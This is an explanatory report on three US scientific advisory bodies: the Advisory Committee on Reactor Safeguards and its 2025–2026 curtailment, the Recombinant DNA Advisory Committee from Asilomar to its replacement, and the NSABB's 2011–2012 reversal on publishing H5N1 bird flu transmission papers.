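Because its review is compulsory, the committee has influence before it writes anything. Its members question the applicant and the regulator's staff at meetings, and both have reason to resolve an objection before it appears in a public letter. A favorable report can therefore follow changes to the design. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor licensing in 1975, has its own large technical staff, so the committee now contributes mostly by finding problems that the staff and the applicant have missed or underrated.

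In 2020, committee members were concerned about the boron in the cooling water of a small modular reactor designed by the American company NuScale. Boron helps control the nuclear reaction. During emergency cooling, water could boil in the core and condense outside it without its boron, and if this diluted water flowed back in, it might restart the reaction. NuScale added holes to the design to let the water mix. Daily Energy Insider's *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez cited this problem and a corrosion issue in Kairos Power's Hermes 2 reactor as ones the committee had found independently. She chose both cases to argue against a bill that would limit the committee, so they do not indicate how often it makes such findings. A change in the physical design is still stronger evidence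 of influence than a favorable vote followed by a license.

### How much referral and publication explain

The AEC had asked both committees for their advice, and the government went ahead despite it. A rule requiring the AEC to consult the General Advisory Committee would have made no difference in 1949, because the AEC consulted it anyway. Such a rule matters when officials would rather not ask for advice, as the FDA recently has not wanted to for many of its drugs.

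Publication might have made more difference to the hydrogen bomb decision, since people outside the government could have judged the advisers' argument before Truman decided. But it might not have changed the result, because publication helps most when someone with power is looking for a reason to object. The reactor advisers had a powerful ally in Congress in Anderson, who wanted to restrain the AEC. The weapons advisers had no such ally, and McMahon wanted the bomb. Much of the 1949 report also concerned weapon design, which the government would have kept secret under almost any rule.

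The bomb and reactor decisions were also made differently. Truman could decide alone whether to build the hydrogen bomb, and in effect he did so at one meeting. A reactor needed a construction permit and then an operating license, so an unresolved objection had at least two chances to affect the outcome. The 1957 law was well suited to reactor licensing because the AEC regularly received applications, which Congress could require it to refer for review. Choices such as whether to build the hydrogen bomb did not arise regularly in this way.

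### The 2025 order and its consequences

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 to reform the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Section 4(b) required the NRC to reduce the functions of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum required by law and to focus the committee's reviews on novel or noteworthy issues. Trump ended discretionary advisory committees that year, but he could not abolish this one because Congress had required it. He could, however, remove work that the NRC's own rules had added. The NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* lists the remaining duties as reviewing new reactor facilities, proposed safety standards, and anything the commissioners refer to the committee.

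After it began applying the order in June 2025, the committee kept working, mostly on new reactor designs. By January 2026 it had only two referred issues concerning existing reactors: the restart of the Palisades plant in Michigan and first-of-a-kind increases in reactor power. It still had 14 groups of new reactor projects on its list, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *ACRS Full Committee and Subcommittee Structure* (2026). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) advertised for new committee members in May 2026.

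In November 2026, the NRC moved to write the narrower role into its regulations through a direct final rule, which takes effect without a separate proposal unless the agency receives significant adverse comments. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change would focus the committee's expertise "where it matters most". The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, also supported it in the announcement, which Newsroom America carried as *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Comments close on December 17, and the rule is due to take effect on February 1, 2027.

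The most detailed account is *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), from an investment newsletter that favors the change. Gayed reports that the rule ends automatic review of 85 upcoming license renewals, which the NRC's regulations required but the Atomic Energy Act did not. It also ends the committee's regular reviews of the NRC's safety research and the committee's practice of starting general studies without the commissioners' approval. Gayed also objects to the old requirement that the commissioners respond within 90 days when the committee recommended a new regulation. FACA imposes no such duty on agencies.

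The savings Gayed cites for license renewals are small, although he calls the committee a bottleneck. At 87.5 staff hours each, all 85 reviews would take about 7,400 hours. Ending the research reviews would save 73,100 hours, nearly ten times as much. The reviews could still delay applicants, but these figures are not evidence of that because they measure staff hours, not waiting time.

Congress may go further than the order could. The House passed the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act in November 2026, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills*. As introduced, the bill would remove the compulsory referral of 1957 and have the advisory committee review a license application only if the commissioners specifically requested it, according to the text from the Office of Rep. Diana Harshbarger (2026), its sponsor. The bill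 needs Senate approval to become law.

Harshbarger argues that Congress required these reviews when regulators had little expertise of their own, and that the reviews now duplicate the NRC staff's work. Under her bill, the committee could still recommend that the NRC look into a safety issue, according to the Office of Rep. Diana Harshbarger's *Harshbarger Introduces Bill to Refocus Nuclear Safety Reviews on Advanced Reactors* (2026). Representative Kathy Castor supported a narrower focus but said the committee should not have to wait for the commissioners' permission to review an application. When a subcommittee amended and voted on the bill in July, Representative Robert Menendez said that more than 400 career staff had left the NRC since January 2025. Castor put the loss at nearly 500 professional staff over two years, as Daily Energy Insider reports. If either figure is right, the argument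 that the NRC has enough expertise of its own is weaker than it was a few years ago.

The commissioners who would decide when to consult the committee also have less protection from the president than they once did. Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, which S&P Global described as unprecedented at the NRC. The Supreme Court has since upheld the president's power to remove the heads of independent agencies. Under the bill as introduced, commissioners could avoid a public safety assessment of a reactor by not requesting one, because the 1957 publication rule applies only to reports the committee has written.

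## How did an advisory committee come to govern genetic engineering research?

Unlike the reactor committee, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) never had a statutory basis. Yet for about twenty years, scientists at any university with NIH money for this research needed RAC review before doing certain genetic experiments. NIH imposed this requirement by making the committee's rules a condition of its grants.

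### From a moratorium to federal rules

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, often different species. They usually put it into a bacterium or other cell, which copies it and may use it to make a new protein.

Molecular biologists could genetically engineer organisms by 1973, and some of them worried that the altered organisms might spread disease, perhaps even cancer. In July 1974, a National Academy of Sciences committee under Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, published a letter asking scientists worldwide to voluntarily put off certain experiments. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting. NIH created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) that October, according to a timeline in the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene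 Transfer Protocols* (2014).

The international meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference center in California. About 150 people attended, mostly scientists, along with 16 journalists and four lawyers. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the safeguards for each experiment matched its estimated hazard, but they wanted the most dangerous experiments to wait. The safeguards included physical ones, such as restricted laboratories, and biological ones, such as host bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

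The RAC first met right after Asilomar and recommended that NIH use the conference's conclusions as interim rules. Most of its members were scientists, and some had helped to start the process. David Hogness of Stanford, who had signed the 1974 letter, led the group that drafted permanent rules. When the committee revised that draft in July 1975, many people wrote to criticize it, most of them for being too lax. Another group of members wrote a stricter version, and in December the committee compared the texts line by line and voted on each item.

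Donald Fredrickson, who had become NIH director that July, then insisted on a public hearing, although no law required one. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson recalls that the news dismayed the RAC's chairman, who had thought the job was done. After the hearing, Fredrickson mainly added administrative provisions to the draft, and NIH issued its Guidelines on June 23, 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the summary of NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. The committee's advice clearly passed the adoption test, because NIH had no detailed rules until the RAC wrote them.

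### Where the committee's power came from

The Guidelines were not regulations, and many of their provisions used "should" where a regulation would use "shall". They became binding in four steps:

1. NIH made them a condition of its money. When they took effect, they covered NIH's own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors, as NIH (1976) announced. Other federal research agencies agreed that autumn to apply them to the work they carried out or paid for.
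2. In 1978, NIH extended them to every recombinant DNA experiment at an institution that received NIH funds for such research, whoever paid for the experiment. A single grant could therefore bring a whole university under the rules.
3. Each institution had to set up a committee, later called an institutional biosafety committee, to review the risks of its projects and check that safety measures were in place. NIH thus got local enforcement without a large inspectorate.
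4. Some experiments needed approval from the NIH director on the RAC's advice. The 1976 rules banned five categories of experiment outright. From 1978, the director could grant exceptions after consulting the RAC and inviting public comment.

The NIH director made the legal decision, but scientists could not get a decision without review by the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC). The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), founded thirty years after the RAC, has never had a comparable role.

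NIH showed in 1980 that it would enforce the condition. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, had tried recombinant DNA without authorization on two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. NIH found that he had violated both the Guidelines and federal rules protecting human subjects. In his foreword to Fredrickson's 2001 memoir, the bioethicist LeRoy Walters recounts that the penalties affected Cline's existing grants and his ability to win new ones for three years. Walters, who served three terms on the RAC, thinks the arrangement worked partly because the federal government paid for most recombinant DNA research in the 1970s and few scientists could afford to lose its support.

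### Criticism and the public members of 1978

Critics objected that researchers were regulating themselves. Scientists who wanted to use the technique had written most of the rules, and the agency that applied them was also a main funder of the work. Local officials in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and several other cities held their own hearings. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research. Some proposals would have replaced the Guidelines with regulations, covered private laboratories, or given oversight to a national commission on which scientists would have had less influence.

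In 1977, a committee of federal agencies told Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, that only a statute could extend the Guidelines to all genetic engineering research in the country. The administration drafted a bill, which Senator Edward Kennedy introduced and then heavily rewrote. Scientific organizations appealed to Congress against this and other bills, and none became law.

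Califano answered part of the criticism without legislation. In late 1978, he added members from outside science to the RAC and took over the power to appoint members from the NIH director. Berg and several other scientists protested, according to the National Library of Medicine, because they feared that laypeople would not understand the technical issues. Walters argues that the change helped the RAC by making its membership look representative of public opinion. The change did little about the other complaint, since NIH still both funded and oversaw the research.

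The committee's narrow expertise had not made the first rules lenient, even though insiders are usually expected to underestimate the dangers of their own work. Fredrickson wrote that the molecular biologists should have consulted experts on infection, who knew how unlikely it was that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could become an epidemic pathogen. The molecular biologists overestimated this danger because it lay outside their field.

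### How NIH relaxed the rules

The Guidelines needed revision within six months, but NIH had not set a procedure for changing them. The RAC began work on a new version in January 1977. That June, a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, reviewed what scientists knew about the bacteria used as hosts, and in September the committee sent Fredrickson a complete rewrite. NIH then held a hearing, consulted experts on viruses and plant diseases, and changed some of the safety levels. Califano's department held another hearing and received 170 letters. The new rules took effect on January 2, 1979, about sixteen months after the RAC proposed them.

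The revised NIH guidelines exempted many experiments that now looked harmless, lowered the safeguards for others and set a procedure for further changes. Opponents had filed two lawsuits in 1977, one to stop recombinant DNA research and the other to block an NIH study of its risks. The court ruled for the government in the second case in March 1978, finding that NIH had taken a "hard look" at the consequences.

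By 1980, some of the Asilomar organizers wanted to make the Guidelines voluntary and abolish the RAC. Fredrickson and the committee's new chairman, the former congressman Ray Thornton, kept the mandatory Guidelines and the RAC but loosened the rules further. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the RAC together delayed the research by two or three years at most. He judges that the committee had essentially finished its original task by about 1982.

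### The lawsuit over field releases

In September 1982, Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos of the University of California, Berkeley, asked permission to apply genetically altered bacteria outdoors to potatoes, tomatoes and beans. The natural bacteria help frost form on plants. The scientists hoped the altered bacteria would displace the natural ones and protect the crops. RAC members asked about the number of test sites, gaps in the information and possible effects on rainfall, then recommended approval by seven votes to five, with two abstentions.

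The director postponed a decision despite the favorable vote. The applicants cut the number of sites from six to one, and in April 1983 the RAC voted 19 to 0 in their favor. The director approved the experiment that June. The minority's doubts probably affected this decision more than the majority's first recommendation did, since the director approved only the smaller version.

Three environmental groups and two individuals sued, and a district court blocked the experiment in May 1984. An appeals court upheld that part of the order. Its opinion, *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (Wright, 1985), was scathing about the RAC's review. The RAC had voted unanimously, but its minutes dealt with the possible spread of the bacteria in one sentence, taken almost word for word from the applicants' proposal. The RAC acknowledged that a few bacteria might travel but did not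 consider their possible effects on the environment.

A House subcommittee had already concluded that the RAC's expertise and jurisdiction limited its ability to assess environmental hazards. The RAC had been set up to review laboratory work, and few of its practices were suited to judging ecological risks.

The court's reasoning also depended on the funding condition. The university argued that the environmental law bound only federal agencies. Wright replied that the university needed NIH's approval because it received NIH funds for recombinant DNA research, and that NIH had to obey the environmental law for its approval to be valid. The condition that gave the RAC its power therefore also let opponents challenge its reviews in court. However, the judges lifted a wider ban on NIH approvals of other releases.

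Other agencies then began to regulate genetically engineered organisms. Morgan's *Biotech Panel Wrestles With Oversight Role* described a committee unsure what work to keep.

### Public review of gene therapy

The RAC later took on gene therapy, which puts genetic material into patients to treat disease. A presidential commission on bioethics called for more oversight in 1982. In response, NIH set up a working group under Walters. By 1985, years before anyone proposed a trial, the group had written more than 100 scientific and ethical questions for researchers to answer.

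The first authorized gene therapy trial began in 1990. Under the procedure NIH published that year, a subcommittee and then the full RAC reviewed each experiment before the NIH director decided whether to approve it (NIH 1996). The RAC discussed proposals in public and published its minutes, while the FDA, which also had to authorize trials, reviewed proposals in private.

This openness was the RAC's main contribution once the FDA had built its own expertise. Researchers could learn from each other's proposals, and patients could see what the experts had asked. But the number of trials grew, many were similar, and their sponsors also had to satisfy the FDA and committees at each hospital or university.

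### The loss of approval power

In 1995, NIH and the FDA agreed that the FDA would lead the review of gene therapy proposals and that the RAC would publicly discuss only novel ones. In July 1996, NIH director Harold Varmus proposed abolishing the RAC. NIH received 71 written comments from scientists, companies, patient groups and others, according to NIH (1997). Opponents included the American Society for Microbiology. NIH kept the committee but in 1997 ended its role in approving individual trials.

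Researchers at institutions with NIH recombinant DNA funding still had to submit their plans, but they could now ignore the RAC's advice. Local committees often relied on that advice, and the FDA took it into account. The RAC publicly discussed 100 percent of proposals in 1992, 37 percent in 2002, and 20 percent in 2012, according to the Institute of Medicine.

In 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, a relatively healthy volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Investigators found, among other failures, that many researchers were sending required reports of serious side effects to the FDA but not to NIH. This may be partly because the FDA could legally halt a trial, while NIH relied mainly on its control of funding. NIH responded by moving the RAC's review ahead of local review, and in 2004 it and the FDA opened a public database of trials.

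NIH later asked the Institute of Medicine, the health arm of the National Academies, whether gene therapy still needed special treatment. Most individual RAC reviews no longer added anything to other oversight and might be slowing research, according to Medical Xpress' *New IOM report assesses oversight of clinical gene transfer protocols* (2013). The Institute of Medicine recommended reviewing a trial only if other bodies could not do so adequately and if it involved one of these problems:

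- a delivery method, vector (the carrier for the genetic material) or genetic material never before used in people;
- safety data from an unproven laboratory or animal model;
- possible toxic effects that were not widely known.

The NIH director would also have been free to refer trials that raised serious social or ethical concerns. The report praised the RAC as a public forum and suggested it as a model for other new technologies.

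NIH went further than this advice. In August 2018 it proposed removing the RAC from the Guidelines (NIH, 2018), and in 2019 it ended the committee's review of individual trials. The Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC) replaced the RAC. The new committee discussed broad subjects such as gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, and did not review experiments. Its charter confined it to technologies on which NIH asked for advice.

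NExTRAC lasted six years. In May 2025, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya emailed members that the committee was closing, according to a news report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society. It held its last meeting on September 29, where Bhattacharya praised its plan for involving the public in clinical research. NIH had filed a new two-year charter five days earlier, according to its *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)*. It probably did so because the committee needed a current charter to meet, so a valid charter does not mean that a discretionary committee will continue.

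### The draft policy of 2026

NIH's August 2026 draft biosafety policy would replace the Guidelines and was open for comment until October 19. The Guidelines apply to research based on the technique it uses, so they cover genetically modified organisms and synthetic genetic material. The draft would also cover toxins, prions and unmodified microbes that cause human disease, but would no longer cover genetically modified plants.

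Money would remain the source of authority, with a slightly longer reach. The Guidelines bind institutions that receive NIH funds for recombinant DNA research. The draft would apply to relevant research at an institution with any NIH funding, even if someone else paid for the project. In a table of changes, NIH (2026) sets out how the system would operate:

| | Current Guidelines | Draft policy |
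|---|---|---|
| Institution's commitment | Registers its biosafety committee and updates NIH each year | Gives a written assurance, which NIH must approve every four years |
| Low-risk experiments | No delegated review | One or more committee members may approve certain kinds |
| Lowering safety levels | NIH must approve | NIH must approve first requests for the two highest-risk groups of microbes; local committees decide most others |
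| Accident reports | Public on request under the Freedom of Information Act | Institution posts them on a public website |

The table assigns decisions to NIH and the local biosafety committees and doesn't mention a national panel of outside experts. If NIH adopts the draft, the local committees will continue without the national committee that wrote their first rules.

### Adaptive oversight or a way to avoid legislation?

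Walters considers the early RAC an excellent model for introducing a new technology. It started cautiously, worked in public and relaxed its rules as knowledge grew. But recombinant DNA proved not to pose unique dangers, so the RAC never had to contain a serious laboratory hazard. Its record is therefore much better evidence that such a committee can loosen rules than that it can tighten them in time.

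The less flattering reading is that scientists used the RAC to keep legislators out, and there is good evidence that this was a motive. Scientific organizations opposed the bills, and Fredrickson wrote that he had worked to preserve the country's research capacity as well as to win public acceptance. Officials introduced many of the features that earned public trust, including the hearing Fredrickson held and the public members Califano appointed. The charge that the rules were too lenient is weaker, because the 1976 rules were stricter than those agreed at Asilomar and later proved stricter than necessary.

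The system also relied on an unusually committed official, Fredrickson, who estimated that he spent at least half his time on recombinant DNA from 1976 to 1978. A later director tried to abolish the committee, and others ended its reviews and then its successor. They did not have to ask Congress first, as a statute would have required.

A law written in 1977 might also have made the rules harder to relax by locking in rules based on that year's fears, as Fredrickson warned. But Congress could have required review of all such research, public or private, and left the safety levels and other technical rules to an agency, much as it had done for reactors.

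The largest drawback of having no statute was that privately funded work was not covered. Companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly submitted proposals voluntarily, but NIH had limited power to protect their trade secrets. A federal court held in June 1984 that NIH could review private firms' proposals for field releases but did not have to, as the Pink Sheet reported. This mattered less in gene therapy because companies usually ran trials at institutions that received NIH money, so the RAC saw nearly all of them. The FDA also had authority over every trial, regardless of who funded it.

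NIH's influence over research weakened as industry spent more. Walters cites NIH figures showing that federal spending on health research and development rose from $6.8 billion in 1986 to $13.4 billion in 1995, while industry spending rose from $6.2 billion to $18.6 billion. The federal share of this combined spending fell from 52 to 42 percent. The 2026 draft would still not bind a private laboratory at an institution without NIH money, and NIH asked the public how to encourage such institutions to comply voluntarily.

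## What happened when the US biosecurity board asked for bird flu papers to be cut?

In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) asked for key details to be cut from two papers on bird flu. Three months later the board reversed its advice, and both papers appeared without the cuts. The board's advice took effect only if officials, editors and researchers chose to follow it.

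### A board built on voluntary restraint

In 2001, mailed letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The attacks led to calls for limits on publishing research that terrorists could use. Many scientists feared that the government would censor research unless they acted first, the microbiologist Ronald Atlas recalled in Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. Atlas was then president-elect of the American Society for Microbiology, one of several societies that wanted researchers to regulate themselves with help from a board of scientists.

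From April 2002 to January 2003, a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, met under Gerald Fink of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, made seven recommendations. One was to create a national advisory board within the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and another, as Shea summarizes, was to leave control of publication to scientists and journals. The committee also listed seven kinds of experiment that called for a security review before they began, including those that would make a pathogen spread more easily and those that would change which species it infects.

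The board's 2004 charter gave it twelve duties, mostly to propose criteria, guidelines and national policies. It could evaluate a particular project only when HHS asked, and by January 2012 it had reviewed six papers. Paul Keim, a microbiologist and the board's acting chairman at the time, said that "most of what we've done is to push back against harsher regulations". John Steinbruner, a security expert at the University of Maryland, said the board "was set up not to do anything" and thought it provided only the appearance of oversight.

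### The 1918 flu papers

The board first met in the summer of 2005 and faced its first test a few months later. Scientists had reconstructed the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, and *Science* and *Nature* were about to publish papers on it when the health secretary consulted the board. Its members unanimously agreed that the scientific benefit outweighed the risk of misuse. They asked for changes to the papers to explain the benefits to public health, and for an accompanying editorial on the security questions, which *Science* printed.

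The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had very little time. *NSABB Past Meetings* lists a closed session on confidential information on September 29, 2005, and the papers appeared on October 6 and 7. If the session concerned these papers, as the dates suggest, the journals had the board's answer about a week before publication. Scientists and editors had nearly completed their decision by then. The board's advice added some explanation to it, and nobody had to give anything up to follow that advice.

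### Two papers on bird flu

The 2011 case was harder because the board wanted information withheld. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had each led a team that produced a form of the H5N1 bird flu virus able to spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but 339 of the 576 people with documented infections since 2003 had died. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH, had funded both projects.

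According to Ehrlich (2014), in *H5N1*, the White House National Security Staff saw the manuscripts and raised its concerns with HHS, which then asked the board for advice. Both projects clearly fell within the Fink committee's categories, and Susan Ehrlich, a retired Arizona appeals judge who was a member of the board, thought that someone should have flagged them long before the results were ready for publication.

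| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2011 | Fouchier announces his results at a conference in Malta |
| October 2011 | The board receives the papers submitted to *Science* and *Nature* |
| November 2011 | The board opposes full publication |
| December 20, 2011 | NIH makes the board's advice public |
| January 20, 2012 | Flu researchers announce a 60-day pause in some H5N1 work |
| February 16–17, 2012 | A World Health Organization (WHO) meeting favors full publication |
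| March 29–30, 2012 | The board reviews revised papers and supports publishing both |
| April 19, 2012 | NIH announces that it and the health secretary agree |
| April 27, 2012 | The Dutch government grants Fouchier an export license |
| May 2, 2012 | *Nature* publishes Kawaoka's paper |
| June 22, 2012 | *Science* publishes Fouchier's paper |

In November the members unanimously opposed publishing the papers in full. In a split vote, they instead recommended publication without key elements, according to Keim (2012), in *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim*. Under this compromise, the journals would report the main finding but omit the methods and other details needed to repeat the work. Vetted researchers and health officials would get the full versions.

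Members of the board explained their reasoning in *Science* on January 31, 2012, in a statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). Until these experiments, scientists had not known whether H5N1 could spread between mammals. The members thought governments needed to know that it could in order to prepare. But they feared that a person, group or government could use the details to make a similar virus, and they judged the potential harm greater than the benefit of full publication. They called their request for cuts an "unprecedented recommendation for work in the life sciences".

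*Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) gives figures that show how unusual the board's request was. Between 2005 and 2008, the publisher of *Nature* identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions as having dual-use potential and rejected none for that reason. Of 16,000 manuscripts sampled from the American Society for Microbiology's journals, three received an extra security review.

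HHS accepted the board's assessment and passed it to the authors and editors as "non-binding" advice. The editors of *Science* and *Nature* acknowledged the concerns but would not agree to cut the papers until the government explained how legitimate researchers would obtain the missing information. This condition was reasonable, but it made the compromise depend on a system for controlled access that did not exist.

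On January 20, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu scientists voluntarily suspended experiments meant to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, as well as work with the viruses they had already made. NIH and other federal agencies agreed to observe the pause. Anthony Fauci, the director of NIAID, later told senators that he had encouraged it. The board had also discussed a moratorium, but on communicating results rather than doing the research. The researchers planned to stop for 60 days but did not resume until January 2013.

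### Why restricted access failed

Twenty-two people attended the WHO meeting in February, including some directly involved in the research and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and cut versions of the papers under tight security and looked for a practical way to handle them. Sharing the removed details only with approved recipients would have required deciding who could see them, who would judge requests, how to send the material safely, and how to keep recipients in many countries from passing it on. National and international laws complicated each step. The participants did not believe anyone could set up such a system quickly.

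Some also doubted that cutting the papers would work. The teams had used familiar methods, so a knowledgeable scientist might work out what was missing. The group agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers, given how urgently it thought health officials needed the information. It preferred full publication, but only after a public communications effort and a review of laboratory safety and security. It thought other research might still need a system for restricted access.

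Steinbruner and colleagues had studied a similar case about five years earlier and concluded that the government would need a way to share sensitive findings with a limited set of approved users. Steinbruner said they had told the board this, to no effect. Keim thought that working out how to distribute the information was "not our job". HHS was the obvious candidate to set up a system. When NIH announced the board's advice in December, it said the government was working on a mechanism, but there was still none by late March.

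This changed the board's choice. Maher reports in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that officials had essentially ruled out redaction, leaving members to vote for full publication or none. Formally, the government had asked the broader question of whether the information should be communicated "and if so, to what extent". But without a way to share the full papers selectively, redaction would have kept the details even from the health officials the board wanted to help. The members who had compromised in November now had to choose between two outcomes that most of them had tried to avoid.

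### The votes and the reasons for them

On March 29 and 30, the board met in closed session to consider revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further scientific clarifications. The authors were not to add anything that would help someone make a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals.

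Keim said the votes differed because the two teams had taken different risks. Kawaoka's team had worked with a less virulent virus, while Fouchier's had started from naturally occurring H5N1. Both laboratories had met or exceeded the safety requirements.

The majority set out its reasons in the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012):

- The revised papers did not appear to enable misuse in the near term, because the viruses they described did not seem to combine high lethality with spread through the air.
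- The findings might help health agencies monitor flu viruses in animals and people, assess their risk and plan vaccine stockpiles.
- Withholding them could damage the international cooperation on which preparation for a flu pandemic depends.
- A new federal policy would catch dangerous research earlier.

The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper did give information that someone could soon misuse. They also doubted the benefits, because flu in nature might evolve differently from flu in a laboratory, and existing surveillance was too slow to spot a dangerous strain before it spread. But they agreed with the majority that the government urgently needed a way to share sensitive findings selectively.

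One change since November was the papers' wording. Yong (2012), in *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance on publishing mutant flu papers?*, reports that the revised manuscripts contained no new data but resolved some ambiguities. Fouchier said that board members had misunderstood how lethal his virus was, and the new version made clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died. Keim suspected that the board would have voted against publication again if the papers had come back unchanged. The clarification did not reassure Thomas Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity center at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. He had seen no public evidence that the virus would be less dangerous to people than natural H5N1.

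The board had also received new information that was not in the papers, from unpublished research on how the virus was evolving in nature and from a classified briefing by the National Intelligence Council and the National Counterterrorism Center. According to Keim, many members came away thinking that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse and that holding the papers back would probably have bad political consequences. He told a Senate hearing that the briefing had a "great effect" on the outcome (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Biological Security*, 2012).

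The members could not check this assessment because the supporting evidence was classified above the level of the briefing, and Keim admitted that they had to take the conclusions largely "on faith". The General Advisory Committee had at least formed its own strategic judgment of the hydrogen bomb, whereas the biosecurity board relied heavily on the judgment of the government it was advising. The board's reversal is therefore weaker evidence of what independent experts thought about the risk than the vote suggests.

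### Osterholm's letter and NIH's reply

Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, voted to publish Kawaoka's paper but not Fouchier's. On April 12, he sent a six-page letter to Amy Patterson, NIH's associate director for science policy, whose office oversaw the board's staff. Someone leaked it the next day. He wrote that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred" and that officials had wanted a way out of a difficult situation more than a careful comparison of risks and benefits. But he said he was not suggesting a sinister motive.

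Patterson answered on April 25. The most detailed accounts of the exchange are two 2012 CIDRAP News articles, *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* and *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*. Osterholm directs the center that publishes CIDRAP News, but both articles closely follow the letters.

| Osterholm's charge | Patterson's reply |
|---|---|
| Officials chose the agenda and speakers to get the result | The aim was a rigorous scientific discussion. Members received a draft agenda on March 21, and staff found no comments from Osterholm |
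| Senior flu experts were missing, although he had tried to get them invited | NIH had received no suggestions from him |
| No disinterested expert discussed whether people with limited skills could repeat the work | Board members were themselves impartial experts, and they discussed this at length |
| Nobody who worked on frontline H5N1 surveillance and control spoke | An Agriculture Department official and a senior WHO official represented that field |
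| The security briefing was incomplete and "useless" | She could not discuss its content, but many members had called it "thorough and helpful" |
| The board had put off the larger policy problem | He had confused the board's narrow task with a wider issue on which the government was already working |

Patterson also objected to Osterholm's statement that officials had asked the board to reconsider its earlier advice. She said the board's task was to assess new versions of the papers. That was the formal assignment, but the members still had to decide again whether the journals should print the details.

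At the Senate hearing on April 26, Keim conceded part of the first charge, agreeing that the list of speakers was biased. The main speakers were the two investigators, who wanted prestigious journals to publish their work, and the third was a collaborator with a similar interest. Keim did not think the bias had done much harm, because scientists routinely question colleagues who want their results accepted. Board members had questioned Fouchier for more than two hours. Fauci also doubted that biased speakers would have swayed such a strong board, and said he trusted the intelligence director to tell the members what they needed to know.

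Keim's defense is fairly convincing on the science, which most members were well equipped to question, but it does not cover the security briefing. Osterholm complained that the briefers had ignored some important dangers, such as researchers repeating the experiments in laboratories without proper precautions. A board of academic scientists had little basis for challenging an intelligence assessment, and no one gave them a competing one.

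Nobody can say whether a different agenda would have changed the result. At least four of the 12 members who supported publishing Fouchier's paper would have had to vote the other way to produce a majority against it. The speakers' bias cannot easily explain the unanimous vote on Kawaoka's paper, which Osterholm joined. Osterholm and Patterson gave contradictory accounts of the missing flu experts.

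The suspicion was hard to dispel, whatever NIH's staff intended, because NIH had funded both studies through Fauci's institute, its staff planned the meeting, and Fauci joined the discussion as a nonvoting member. Ehrlich, who also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, later proposed replacing the board with a presidential commission. The commission would have its own staff and budget, set its own agenda, and limit a funding agency's part in discussions of research it had paid for. She said secrecy added to the problem because members could not correct false reports about their deliberations without breaking confidentiality.

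### The policy issued the same week

At the end of the meeting's first day, the government released a policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC), meaning life sciences research that someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. The policy told federal agencies to review the research they conducted or funded on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. It drew on the board's definition of DURC and on seven categories of experiment derived from the Fink committee's list. Agencies had 60 days to list the relevant projects and 90 days to decide how to reduce their risks. They could ask for changes to an experiment or voluntary cuts to a paper, classify the work, or withdraw funding.

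The policy covered few projects at first. Fauci told the senators that NIAID had identified 10 of 381 outside grants and contracts as DURC, seven of them on influenza, and none of 404 projects by its own scientists. The policy did not cover research done without federal money.

In 2007 the board had proposed a framework for overseeing such research, and Rappert writes that it was still waiting for an official response when the H5N1 dispute began. When NIH announced the board's advice in December 2011, it also said the government was developing an oversight policy. Much of the policy's content therefore came from the board, though the dispute probably made it urgent. Keim said the policy in turn affected his view of the two papers, because his main worry had always been what experiments would come next.

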